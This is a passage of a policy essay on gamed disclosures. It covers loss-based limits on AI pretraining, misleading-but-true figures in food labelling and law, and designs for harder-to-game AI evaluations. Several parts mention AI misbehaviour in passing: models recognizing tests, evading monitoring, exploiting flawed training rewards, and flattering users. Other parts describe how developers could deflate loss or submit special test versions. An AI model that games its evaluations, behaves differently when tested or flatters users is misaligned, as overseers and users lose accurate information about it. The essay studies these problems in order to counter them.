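If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit on loss would roughly halve the speed of progress, with scores rising by about 14 points over two years instead of 27. Ivanov calls this the most that a limit could achieve, and he isn't sure the result carries over to closed models. The developers in his data were free to improve their models in both stages. If a limit prevented improvement in the first, they would presumably move money and researchers to the second, and scores might rise faster than they did in his sample. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build even smarter systems despite the limit.

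Kaplan also raises such a shift as his third drawback, worrying that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will behave in ways nobody intended. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated environments and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. The worry is credible, because a model can learn to exploit a badly written scoring rule, as the cheating on programming benchmarks showed. It is harder to say how much a limit would add to the risk, because companies are already expanding this kind of training without one.

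A limit on loss also wouldn't stop developers from discovering better pretraining methods and saving them for later. Larsen and colleagues warn that someone could steal these methods, or that a company could catch up quickly once the limit was relaxed. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic has raised the same problem. Larsen and colleagues still think the delay could be worthwhile, as long as the later burst of progress doesn't do more harm than the extra time does good.

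### A model that never writes the letter Z

The second drawback Kaplan names is that a developer could easily make its model's loss worse without making the model weaker. As an extreme example, Larsen and colleagues are sure that someone could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes the loss infinite, and the model would comply with any limit based on loss.

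An infinite loss would be easy to notice, but a developer could use the same method to raise the loss by a smaller amount. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, and one in every 100 tokens of the test text contains a Z. The developer trains the model to give each of those tokens a probability of one in a million. Each one then adds 13.8 to the total instead of about 0.7, and the average rises to 0.83. The developer could restore the letter during later training, which the reported loss doesn't reflect. The reported 0.83 would be a correct measurement of the pretrained model, so the developer would be gaming the score rather than misreporting it.

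An auditor who suspected this trick could recalculate the loss without those tokens and get 0.70 again. Larsen and colleagues expect subtler versions exist. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company has hidden.

Some cases would be hard to judge even with full access. A company might start training its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, instead of predicting the next token. It might have good technical reasons for a change that also raises the loss. It could also train on data that makes its models worse at predicting the test text, in a way that a little more training doesn't easily undo. An auditor would have to decide whether the company would have made the same choice without the limit, and may not be able to tell from the code alone.

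Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thought it would surely be easy to raise a model's loss while barely affecting the abilities that matter. Manheim replied that loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, although he agreed that a developer could easily sabotage its result on a particular dataset. Both can be right, because raising a benchmark score by honest means requires a better model, whereas anyone can make a model worse at predicting one kind of text. Loss may therefore be fairly hard to game for a company that wants its model to look capable, but easy for one that wants to stay under a limit.

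Nobody is known to have gamed the score in either direction. There is no limit yet on how low loss can go, so developers don't have that reason to make theirs look high. OpenAI took a commercial risk by publishing figures that show competitors how capable its models are.

Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite these problems, if a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They expect that outsiders would notice blatant gaming and that the companies could then amend the standard. They think a limit on loss is better than nothing but worse than other ways of slowing AI development. They would like it much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused training methods.

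### Kaplan's counterproposal

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three more: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Overall capability could be measured by a score such as the Epoch index. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, because outsiders can't otherwise test models that a company hasn't released. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed to track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power.

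These measures could work alongside a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would wait a set number of days before using it internally to develop stronger AI.

A capability score would have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o3. But unlike loss, it depends on how well testers draw out the model's abilities, so a company that wanted a low score could put less effort into the test. If the test is whether a model can evade monitoring, the model may also recognize that it is being tested. Research speed may be the hardest to measure, because someone has to estimate how fast the same company would have progressed without AI, and the company's own staff are best placed to make that estimate.

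## Whether a true but gamed figure deceives

If a developer taught its model to avoid the letter Z and then published the inflated loss, the number would be correct. A food company that prints 0 for 0.4 grams of trans fat is also publishing a correct number. Both could answer a charge of deception by saying they printed nothing false. The strength of that defense depends largely on how much of the figure the firm chose itself.

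### The compliance defense

The food company has the better case because it didn't write the rounding rule and has to follow it. According to *Hawkins v. The Kroger Company* (Block, 2018), a federal court opinion about breadcrumbs, the rules required the nutrition panel to show zero for amounts under half a gram. A company that printed 0.4 grams there would break the rules.

If a manufacturer's rivals all print 0 for trans fat, printing a more exact figure could leave shoppers worse informed. Suppose one spread has 0.3 grams per serving and another has 0.4. If only the first manufacturer printed its true amount, shoppers would see 0.3 next to 0 and might buy the spread with more trans fat. The honest manufacturer would lose sales, and the label would be less useful for comparing products, which is its main purpose. As long as everyone follows the same rule, a 0 means "less than half a gram"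 on every package, and anyone can look that up.

Industry made a similar argument in POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola, a dispute about juice that reached the US Supreme Court in 2014. Coca-Cola said that its label followed the FDA's rules, and that private lawsuits would undermine the agency's authority and the national uniformity Congress wanted, according to the legal site JD Supra. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *POM Wonderful LLC v. Coca-Cola Co* summarizes a brief in which the business lobby supported Coca-Cola and objected that such suits add requirements to the FDA's. Before the ruling, many judges and food-industry lawyers thought that nobody could sue a seller for false advertising if the small print disclosed the ingredients correctly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules against false advertising on food, drink labels* (2014).

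The defense covers only what the rule specifies. A regulator that tells manufacturers how to round hasn't told them to shrink the serving until the amount rounds to zero. Competition explains why one firm can't easily stop on its own, but that firm could still ask for a stricter rule that binds everyone. European carmakers lobbied to keep a generous assumption about how often people charge plug-in hybrids, so they can hardly blame the regulator for the flattering ratings. AI developers can seldom use the defense, because they usually pick their own tests.

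### Misleading someone with the truth

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how a true statement can convey something false. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), he argued that listeners assume a speaker is trying to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion requires. From that assumption they infer more than the words mean, and Grice called such an inferred meaning an implicature. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, although the teacher never wrote that.

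If a developer announces that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests, readers will assume that the test was fair and that the developer doesn't know of a much worse result. The developer can prevent that inference by adding, for example, that the rate falls to 80% in long conversations.

But the inference depends on the speaker having chosen what to say. A shopper who knows that the law dictates the 0 on a nutrition panel has no reason to think the manufacturer is vouching for it, whereas the manufacturer chooses to print the same 0 in large letters on the front of the package.

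In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), the philosopher Jennifer Saul argued that deliberately misleading people is generally no better than lying to them. Saul imagines a man who wants to kill a guest who has a severe peanut allergy, so he cooks the meal in peanut oil. When the guest asks whether there are peanuts in it, the man could lie and call the meal safe, or truthfully reply that he didn't put any peanuts in. It would be absurd to think better of him for choosing the true answer.

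People who disagree often argue that a misled listener shares the blame for drawing the false conclusion. This argument has some force when the listener can ask follow-up questions, and Saul makes an exception for special settings such as a courtroom, where a lawyer can press a witness who gives an evasive answer. A shopper reading the label on a margarine tub can't ask questions. Saul's example also involves someone who means to deceive, and a manufacturer that prints a zero because the rules require it may not.

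### Experiments on paltering

Psychologists call it paltering when someone uses true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) compared it with lying in a face-to-face negotiation. Each of 80 students played the owner of a piece of land, which was worth much more if the buyer planned to develop it commercially. The buyer, who was secretly working for the researchers, did plan to. When the student asked, the buyer told the truth, lied, or replied that "we have only ever developed residential property before." The researchers revealed the buyer's real plan afterwards.

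| Buyer's answer | Lowest price sellers would accept | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Buyer's honesty, rated by sellers after the reveal (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | $53.6 million | 92% | 6.0 |
| True but misleading | $46.5 million | 8% | 3.0 |
| Lie | $45.2 million | 3% | 2.3 |

The misleading answer worked about as well as the lie, and the sellers resented it about as much. None of the differences between the last two rows was statistically significant, but the study had so few people that it could have missed a modest difference.

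People who palter, or mislead with true statements, judge themselves more kindly than the people they mislead do. In an online version with 98 pairs, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers they misled rated it at 2.8. In another experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. Of those choosing between the truth and paltering, 71% paltered. Of those choosing between the truth and lying, 55% lied, even though lying had an 80% chance of making the sale and paltering had 60%. If managers think the same way, they will find the compliance defense more convincing than their customers do.

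People also judged their own paltering to be less ethical when it answered a direct question. The researchers told 255 people to imagine that they had paltered about a car's engine, either in reply to a direct question or without one. Those in the first group rated the ethics of their conduct at 2.7 out of 7, compared with 3.4 in the second. A compulsory reporting field is rather like a direct question, so a misleading entry there may be worse than the same figure in an advertisement, although the law sometimes treats the advertisement more strictly.

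In a survey of 184 executives, 52% reported paltering in some or most of their negotiations, but this result needs more caution than the others. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of the co-authors say Francesca Gino was involved in collecting the data for this survey but not for the other studies. Harvard concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in other work, which she denies.

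A firm that games a label also runs less risk to its reputation than the buyers in these negotiation experiments did. The sellers always learned the truth at the end, whereas most shoppers never find out how much trans fat is in a product labeled as having zero.

### The argument from unequal knowledge

The argument from implicature depends on what readers infer, but another argument against gamed figures starts from the reason for disclosure. Firms have to disclose because they know things about their products that the public can't find out. If a firm reports a figure it knows to be unrepresentative, the public still doesn't know those things, so the disclosure hasn't served its purpose.

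A true but gamed figure can leave people worse off than no figure at all. Suppose buyers think that a model gives dangerous answers to somewhere between 1% and 20% of harmful requests. The developer knows that the rate is about 12% in long conversations, which is how most people use the model, but it reports 2% from a test with single questions. Buyers whose range included the true rate are now confident in a figure that is far too low.

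Taken too far, the argument would require firms to correct every mistake a reader might make, and labels would have too many footnotes to be useful. A sensible limit is to apply it only when the gap is big enough to change a reader's decision. The argument also gives firms a reason not to test, because a developer that never tests long conversations has no 12% figure to disclose. To avoid that, firms would also need a duty to test, at least where the test is cheap and the problem is easy to foresee.

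The argument is weakest against a manufacturer that follows a rounding rule it didn't choose. The manufacturer knows about the 0.4 grams and the shopper doesn't, but most of the blame belongs to whoever wrote the rule. The manufacturer could still disclose the amount. According to *Reid v. Johnson & Johnson* (Callahan, 2015), a court opinion about a margarine substitute, the FDA told one company in a warning letter that it could truthfully specify the amount of trans fat per serving on its label. But I wouldn't call a manufacturer deceptive for leaving the panel as the law requires.

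A developer that chose its own test set-up has much less excuse. No regulator made it use single questions, and it may have seen the results of the alternatives. Every test needs some set-up, so a developer that follows a benchmark's published default is acting reasonably unless it knows that the default gives a badly misleading result. Describing the set-up in a footnote helps, but a reader can't work out the 12% from the words "single questions". Meta disclosed that its Llama 4 score came from an experimental version, but customers still had no score for the model they could download. Volkswagen's laboratory readings were also accurate, and that doesn't excuse its software.

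Whether withholding an internal result misleads readers depends on what else the developer has published. Readers know they lack information if it publishes nothing about biological weapons, but if it publishes a reassuring score and withholds a worse one, they will probably assume the reassuring score reflects everything it found. The developer may have good reasons for secrecy, since the details of a dangerous test could help an attacker. But it can usually withhold the method and still disclose that a tougher test produced a worse result.

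The confidential summaries that SB 53 requires for internally used models are a compromise of this sort. The California Legislature adopted them after dropping a requirement to publish the assessments.

### Pomegranate juice and margarine

Coca-Cola sold a juice blend that was 0.3% pomegranate, 0.2% blueberry, and mostly apple and grape. The label displayed "pomegranate blueberry" prominently, with "flavored blend of 5 juices" in much smaller type. FDA rules let a company name a minor juice this way if the label indicates that the juice is there as a flavor. POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, sued under the Lanham Act, a federal law that protects businesses from competitors' false advertising.

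The Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that following the FDA's rules didn't prevent the suit. *POM Won* (2014), a post on law professor Rebecca Tushnet's 43(B)log, summarizes the reasons. The FDA doesn't approve juice labels in advance or pursue every objectionable one, and competitors often know more than the agency about how buyers react to marketing. The federal government had proposed blocking suits over anything the FDA specifically required or authorized, but the justices worried that courts would struggle to tell what the agency had authorized from what it had merely tolerated. Tushnet thinks a company could still defend a statement the FDA requires, such as "zero fat" on a food with a trace of fat.

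POM then lost at trial in 2016, when a jury took less than a day to find that POM hadn't proved that Coca-Cola misled consumers, according to Kelley Drye's *Coca-Cola Wrings the Last Drops out of POM’s False Advertising Litigation Campaign*. POM brought four such cases and won none. In the case against Welch's, the jury found that the company had intentionally misled buyers but that this hadn't injured POM.

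An AI developer has less protection than Coca-Cola had, because it can't point to detailed federal rules on how to test or advertise a model. A rival could sue over a launch chart that compares the most common of 64 answers with a competitor's single attempt. The rival would have to prove that the chart misled customers and that it lost business as a result. That may be harder than in a case about juice, since many customers for AI models employ engineers who read the footnotes. It is also unclear whether a system card counts as advertising. No court appears to have decided a case like this over a benchmark score.

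The margarine case was about Benecol, a spread made with partially hydrogenated oil. The manufacturer had to list 0 grams of trans fat in the nutrition panel, but it also printed "No Trans Fat" on the outside of the package. A customer, Robert Reid, sued under California's consumer laws. The appeals court let the case go ahead because a duty to print a figure in the panel "is not a license to make that statement elsewhere on the product", as Callahan put it. The manufacturer explained the half-gram rule on the inner packaging, which most people would see only after buying the spread. The court also doubted that shoppers knew that partially hydrogenated oil contains trans fat, so the ingredient list didn't settle whether the claim was misleading.

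In the breadcrumbs case three years later, the same court applied this reasoning to "0g Trans Fat per serving" on the front of the package. The company had to print that zero in the panel, but a customer could sue over the same zero elsewhere on the package. This fits Grice's account well, because only the zero on the front was the company's choice.

The judges were mainly interpreting FDA regulations, though, and these don't fully follow the philosophy. They allow "no fat" on a food with 0.4 grams of fat, but not "no trans fat" on one with 0.4 grams of trans fat. According to the food-law blog Daily Intake (2015), the FDA had also indicated in warning letters that it accepted "0 g trans fat" with suitable disclosures, which makes the breadcrumbs decision look rather strict. Both rulings only allowed the cases to continue, without holding the company liable.

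The margarine case would matter most to AI developers if a regulator required them to publish a particular score. A developer might then be safe reporting the score on the official form, beside the test conditions, but not advertising the number alone. This is only an analogy, because the court relied on a food regulation that treats the panel differently from the rest of the package. Until then, a developer can't argue that the law made it publish the number, and a customer suing under California's consumer laws would have to show that the claim was likely to deceive the public.

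### California's ban on misleading statements

SB 53 bars frontier AI developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the ban also covers statements about whether a company follows its own safety framework. A true statement can therefore violate the act if it is materially misleading.

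Suppose a model completes 8% of hacking tasks without special tools and 35% with them. Its developer publishes only the 8% and concludes that the model adds little to the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. The 8% is correct, but the conclusion could be materially misleading if the developer knew about the 35%.

The act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists this exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill. The developer's statement might qualify if experts had advised it that real attackers couldn't build the tools. But the developer would have trouble showing good faith if it chose the weaker test to avoid triggering its own safeguards. Even a sincere belief wouldn't be enough if no careful developer would have shared it.

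The ban is also narrow. The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The ban would not normally cover an inflated score in mathematics or customer service. The maximum penalty is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. For a company above the act's $500 million revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

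A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong summary of the act, objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. That is plausible for interviews and blog posts, where saying nothing is safer. It is less of a problem for the required reports, because large developers have to summarize their risk assessments, and the exception protects honest mistakes that were reasonable.

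No court appears to have interpreted the ban yet. The hardest case may be a developer that publishes an accurate, reassuring score, draws no conclusion from it, and withholds a worse result. A court would have to decide whether the score alone is a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and how much worse the hidden result must be before the omission is material.

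## Designing reporting fields that are harder to game

Courts act only after a misleading figure has reached readers. The people who write a label's rules can make gaming harder from the start by changing how the test works, who runs it or what a firm has to report alongside the result. Each of these changes has drawbacks, and one dispute about vacuum cleaners led to the loss of the label.

### Tests that resemble ordinary use

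From September 2014, vacuum cleaners sold in the European Union carried an energy label based on tests with an empty dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, argued that this misled buyers, because a machine can lose suction and use more energy as it fills. Dyson also argued that the label gave manufacturers no reason to invest in preventing the loss. The European Commission replied that only tests with an empty container gave results that different laboratories could compare.

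In *Dyson v Commission* (2018), the EU's General Court annulled the energy labeling rules for vacuum cleaners. The law behind the rules required information about energy consumption "during use". A higher court had already interpreted this to require a scientifically valid test under conditions as close as possible to actual use, with the container filled to some level. The Commission's test used an empty container, so the judges rejected it without deciding whether a valid test with a part-filled container existed. They noted that if none did, the Commission could have asked lawmakers to change the law.

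The judges couldn't remove just the empty-container test, because all the information on the label depended on it. Buyers lost the whole label, and vacuum cleaners still don't have one, according to the European Commission's *Vacuum Cleaners* page. *EU court annuls energy labels for vacuum cleaners* (2018), from the EEB, a network of environmental groups, reported experts' warnings that significant energy savings were at stake. Separate limits on power and energy use stayed in force, so the EU kept at least some of the savings.

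Five years later, Commission staff circulated a draft for a new label. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2023) reports that laboratories had found more realistic tests, including one with a part-filled container, acceptably reproducible. An industry group had found that part-filling the container lowered the share of dust machines picked up from carpet by an average of only 1.4 percentage points. Pushing the nozzle back and forth three times instead of five lowered it by 5.6%.

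The small average loss doesn't prove Dyson wrong, because a label has to rank products. Suppose one cleaner picks up 80% of the dust whether it is empty or part-full, and another picks up 81% when empty and 78% when part-full. The average loss is 1.5 points, but the second cleaner ranks higher when both are empty and lower when both are part-full.

The draft would also prohibit boost modes during the test and require a universal nozzle, which would block the kind of special preparation that European carmakers used. But the proposed label leaves out cleaning performance, so a manufacturer could earn a better energy class with a machine that cleans less well, as long as it meets a legal minimum. More realistic units can also have side effects. For example, people took the FDA's larger serving sizes as advice to eat more.

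AI developers face a similar choice between realism and repeatability. Single-question tests are easy to repeat but may miss what happens in long conversations. A developer could instead measure a sample of real conversations, as OpenAI did to estimate how many users show signs of distress. A model can't behave differently for such a test, because it can't be distinguished from ordinary work. But outsiders can't rerun private conversations, and two developers' rates would be hard to compare because their users may ask for different things.

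### When to hide the test

A regulator can also stop firms from tuning a product to the test by not telling them what it will cover, though this doesn't always work. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses speeding to explain why. If the police can watch only a few roads and drivers don't know which, the risk of being caught on any one road may be too small to slow anyone down. Announcing the locations at least slows drivers on those roads.

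Suppose a safety test covers two of ten kinds of dangerous request, and a developer gains $5 million for each tested kind that its model handles well. If the developer doesn't know which two the test will cover, making the model handle any one kind well has a one-in-five chance of earning the $5 million, so it is worth $1 million on average.

| Cost of fixing one kind | Kinds fixed if the test is announced | Kinds fixed if it is hidden |
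|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 2 | 10 |
| $3 million | 2 | 0 |
| $6 million | 0 | 0 |

In general, if the test covers *k* of *n* kinds and the reward is *R* for each, hiding which kinds it covers works better when a fix costs less than *R × k/n*, and announcing them works better when a fix costs between that amount and *R*. Lazear applies the same reasoning to schools, arguing that students who find learning hard need to know exactly what the test requires, while more able students learn more from a vaguer standard.

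A regulator that wants to hide an expensive test can increase the amount of money at stake. With $20 million at stake for each kind, the developer in the second row would fix all ten kinds. Hiding the test is pointless if it already covers everything that matters. For example, the trans fat label worked well even though manufacturers knew exactly what it would report.

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies a scheme that hides the weights on a worker's tasks. The worker has two tasks and knows which is easier. The employer doesn't know, and wants both done. If the worker knows how much each task counts, they put too much of their effort into the easier one. The employer can instead announce two possible sets of weights and choose between them at random after the work is done.

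For example, suppose a developer has ten engineers, and each can add 11 points to a model's speed score or 10 to its safety score. If both scores count equally, the developer puts everyone on speed, and the two scores average 55. Now suppose a coin toss will decide which score counts. With everyone on speed, the developer gets 110 or 0, which still averages 55. If it splits the engineers evenly, it gets 55 or 50, which averages 52.5. A developer that dislikes risk will give up the 2.5 points to avoid the chance of a zero.

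A developer that doesn't mind the risk will still assign everyone to work on speed, and Ederer and colleagues found that a transparent scheme does better in that case. It also does better if the employer knows which task is easier or doesn't much need both done. Even when secrecy works, the worker bears more risk and will want higher pay for it. For AI developers, the equivalent might be losing a contract for a good model because of a coin toss.

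### Private questions with a public design

AI testers have another reason for secrecy, because models can memorize published questions. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones, according to Truong, Wang and colleagues in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* They recommend keeping a benchmark's content private, including its questions, answers and scoring thresholds, while publishing its design, which covers what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

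The SAT, the American college entrance exam, works this way. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. NIST similarly keeps the images it uses to test face recognition software private, often even after a test is over, and publishes detailed results for every company.

Test questions are harder to keep secret when the test-taker is an AI model. A student forgets most of the SAT, but a tester who runs a commercial model over the internet sends every question to the developer's computers, and the developer could store the questions and train on them later. Scale AI, which runs the private SEAL leaderboards, has blocked models that may already have been exposed to the questions. Replacing the questions regularly also helps, but it costs money and makes scores from different years harder to compare.

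Outsiders also can't scrutinize private tests. FutureHouse found the doubtful answers in Humanity's Last Exam because it could read the questions. If a private test had the same flaw, outsiders couldn't find it because they would see only the scores. They also couldn't check whether the tester favored anyone. Scale AI sells training data to AI developers whose models it ranks, so a customer's training data might resemble the test even if nobody intended it.

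Truong and colleagues rely on case studies, which show that organizations can combine private questions with a public design but don't measure how much gaming this prevents. This approach doesn't prevent all gaming. Meta tested 27 private variants on LMArena, even though users there constantly supply new questions.

A tester can publish some of the questions for outsiders to scrutinize and withhold the rest. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government department ISED, suggests comparing scores on the two parts. If a model gets 72% on 200 published questions and 60% on 200 similar withheld ones, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The post warns that testers would need to withhold a large share of the questions, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar questions for training.

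### Letting someone else measure

US nursing home ratings provide a long test of outside measurement alongside self-reporting. Since 2008, Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older people, has rated homes from one to five stars, based partly on state inspectors' visits and partly on staffing figures and quality measures. For years, the homes reported their own staffing and most of the quality measures.

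The inspection sets the starting score, and the other two parts can add or subtract stars. According to Brookings' *Five star ratings for sub par service*, a home with an average inspection score of three stars could reach five through the figures it reported itself. Homes had good reason to seek a higher rating. Werner and colleagues, cited in Brookings (2016), found that after the ratings came out, one-star homes' market share fell by 8% and five-star homes' share rose by more than 6%.

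Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018), in *Winning at All Costs*, used financial records and patients' complaints to look for inflated ratings among 1,219 California nursing homes between 2009 and 2013. They built a model to predict the ratings of homes that showed no sign of inflating their figures, then used it to estimate the highest rating each of the other homes could plausibly have earned (NIHCM Foundation, *Do Nursing Homes Inflate Their Medicare Star Ratings*, 2017). They counted a home as a likely inflator if its actual rating was higher than that estimate.

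The trade magazine Chief Healthcare Executive reported that, by this method, 6% to 8.5% of the homes had inflated their figures, or roughly 73 to 104 homes. The method can wrongly flag a home that is good in some way the model doesn't capture, and it misses homes that inflate only a little. A home that invents staff hours is misreporting rather than gaming, and misreporting is the problem an outside measurer can best stop.

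In spring 2018, Medicare replaced nursing homes' self-reported staffing figures with payroll data. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) found an average of 3.85 staff hours per resident per day, but staffing was about 17% lower at weekends, a drop that even an accurate average hides. That works out at roughly 4 hours on a weekday and 3.4 on a Saturday or Sunday. In July 2022, Medicare used the payroll data to add weekend staffing and staff turnover to its staffing rating, as described in *Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite*.

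These changes left several gaps. The turnover measure misses a growing number of short-term workers, according to *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes*. Homes still report most of the quality measures themselves, and *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* cites recent research that found substantial underreporting on at least some of them. Inspections take place every 9 to 15 months, and critics say homes can predict them and fix problems before inspectors arrive, according to *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores*.

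### Who chooses and pays an AI auditor

The six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. A company may therefore choose its auditor before anyone has settled what the auditor will check.

Each company also hires its own auditor, which is a weaker arrangement than Medicare's inspections. Suppose three out of ten qualified auditors would approve a borderline safety control. If a public body assigned an auditor at random, the control would pass 30% of the time. A company that knows the auditors' records can hire one of the three and be sure the control will pass. Even if every auditor is honest, the lenient ones will get more work. Carmakers likewise paid the laboratories that ran the old European fuel test.

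A public body could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers. This has drawbacks too. Few people outside the companies know how to test the most capable models, and random assignment might send a biologist to review cybersecurity. Developers would also have to trust strangers with unreleased models.

A company should at least disclose its arrangement with its auditor. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every audit report cover six things: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed the work. Access matters because an auditor with two days and a public version of the model will find less than one with two months and a version without safeguards.

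Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they covered each point, from 0 for nothing to 2 for comprehensive. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, 0.35 for access, and 0.15 for selection and pay. Seventeen of the reports disclosed nothing about selection and pay, including all seven from the outside testers Apollo, METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The scores measure only disclosure, so an auditor with a serious conflict of interest could score 2 by describing it fully. Readers would still have to decide how much to trust the result.

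### Reporting the conditions with the score

When a developer chooses its own test settings, readers at least need to know what they were. STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its items include the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the effort put into elicitation, the uncertainty in the score and how human experts did on the same test.

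*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the checklist with reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. One test in OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, while no test in Google DeepMind's met more than five.

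The omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, which suggests no progress. It had used a version where the model picks one correct answer. When the test's creators later used a harder version, which requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The creators published their recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it. Google compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the others.

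The comparison needs some care because Reed and his co-authors helped write STREAM and applied it to reports that came out before it existed. They also picked companies that already disclosed more than most, so the wider industry was probably doing worse at the time. They thought reporting was becoming more detailed, and reports from 2026 may well omit less.

Evaluation Cards, the format behind the audit of published results described earlier, puts less of the work on developers. Software collects results that are already public and attaches each score to a path with up to five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to the scoring rule. It then flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, whether the developer or an outsider ran the test, and differences between versions of the same test. Reuel and colleagues made the fields optional because developers have seldom adopted forms they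 must fill in by hand.

Optional fields make the format easy to adopt, but they also let a developer leave an awkward field blank. Readers can at least see the blank, whereas a normal launch announcement doesn't show what was left out. But neither format can display a test result that a developer never published. To make such omissions visible, developers would have to register their tests before running them. If a developer registered 20 tests and reported ten, readers would know to ask about the other ten.

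### Declaring which model took the test

STREAM calls for developers to report the exact version they tested, but customers also need to know whether they will get that version. A reporting field could require developers to state that the tested and released versions are identical or list the differences, and to publish a second score for the released model if the differences affect the result. Meta would then have had to test the ordinary Llama 4 Maverick before advertising the experimental version's score.

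A developer that declares that customers get the same model it submits for testing, and then submits a special version, has made a false statement. That is easier to prove and punish than gaming without a declaration. For models that anyone can download, the tester can publish a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if someone alters the file. For models that run only on the developer's computers, an auditor would have to check that customers get the model that was tested.

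The declaration also has to expire, because developers update their models after release. Staufer and colleagues suggest that evaluation reports state what would make them out of date, such as substantial further training. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to retest GPT-4o before the update that made it flatter users.

### Several figures instead of one cut-off

A second figure can show how little a firm did to get inside a threshold. Suppose flights count as late if they are delayed by 15 minutes or more, and 20 of an airline's 100 flights are late, ten of them by exactly 15 minutes. If the airline speeds up those ten by one minute each, its share of late flights falls from 20% to 10%, but its average delay falls by only 0.1 minutes. The trick would be much less useful if the ranking showed both figures.

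AI developers can report how often attacks succeed within one, ten and 100 attempts, give results with and without tools, and state how much each score could vary by chance. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly could plausibly score anywhere from 74% to 89% on a similar set of questions, so a rival that scores 87% may be no better.

More figures mean more work for readers. Medicare introduced star ratings partly because too much information can lead people to choose badly, and British investors told the FCA's researchers that they value a single headline cost. A sensible compromise is one headline figure that the regulator defines, with the details underneath. Firms will still concentrate on the headline. They may also advertise whichever detail suits them, unless a rule like the SEC's for fund fees ties advertisements to the standard table.

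### What each design leaves open

| Design | Gaming it makes harder | Gaming it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic test | Tuning the product to artificial conditions | Choosing the most flattering realistic test |
| Hidden questions | Memorizing answers or practicing on the test | Testing many versions and publishing the best |
| Outside measurement | Little by itself; it mainly stops misreporting | Preparing for predictable visits, hiring a lenient auditor |
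| Conditions reported with the score | Comparing results from unequal settings | Withholding a worse result |
| Declaration of the tested model | Submitting a special version | Models that recognize tests |
| Several figures | Stopping just inside a threshold | Advertising only the best figure |

Some of the designs also conflict with each other. Hidden questions make it harder for outsiders to check the conditions, and a realistic test may give results that vary too much to support a strict limit.

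A more general objection is that firms will try to game any new field. ISED's post warns that overly rigid reporting could encourage gaming. The nursing home turnover measure may already be an example, since a home that relies on short-term workers can look more stable than it is.

But some fields are meant to become targets. In the earlier example of a firm with ten engineers, the product got worse because the label covered only one of its two qualities. If the label reported both, and buyers gave them equal weight, the firm would go back to five engineers on each. A new field can also make an old trick useless. If funds had to report commissions and expenses as one total, a manager would gain nothing by moving research costs from one to the other.

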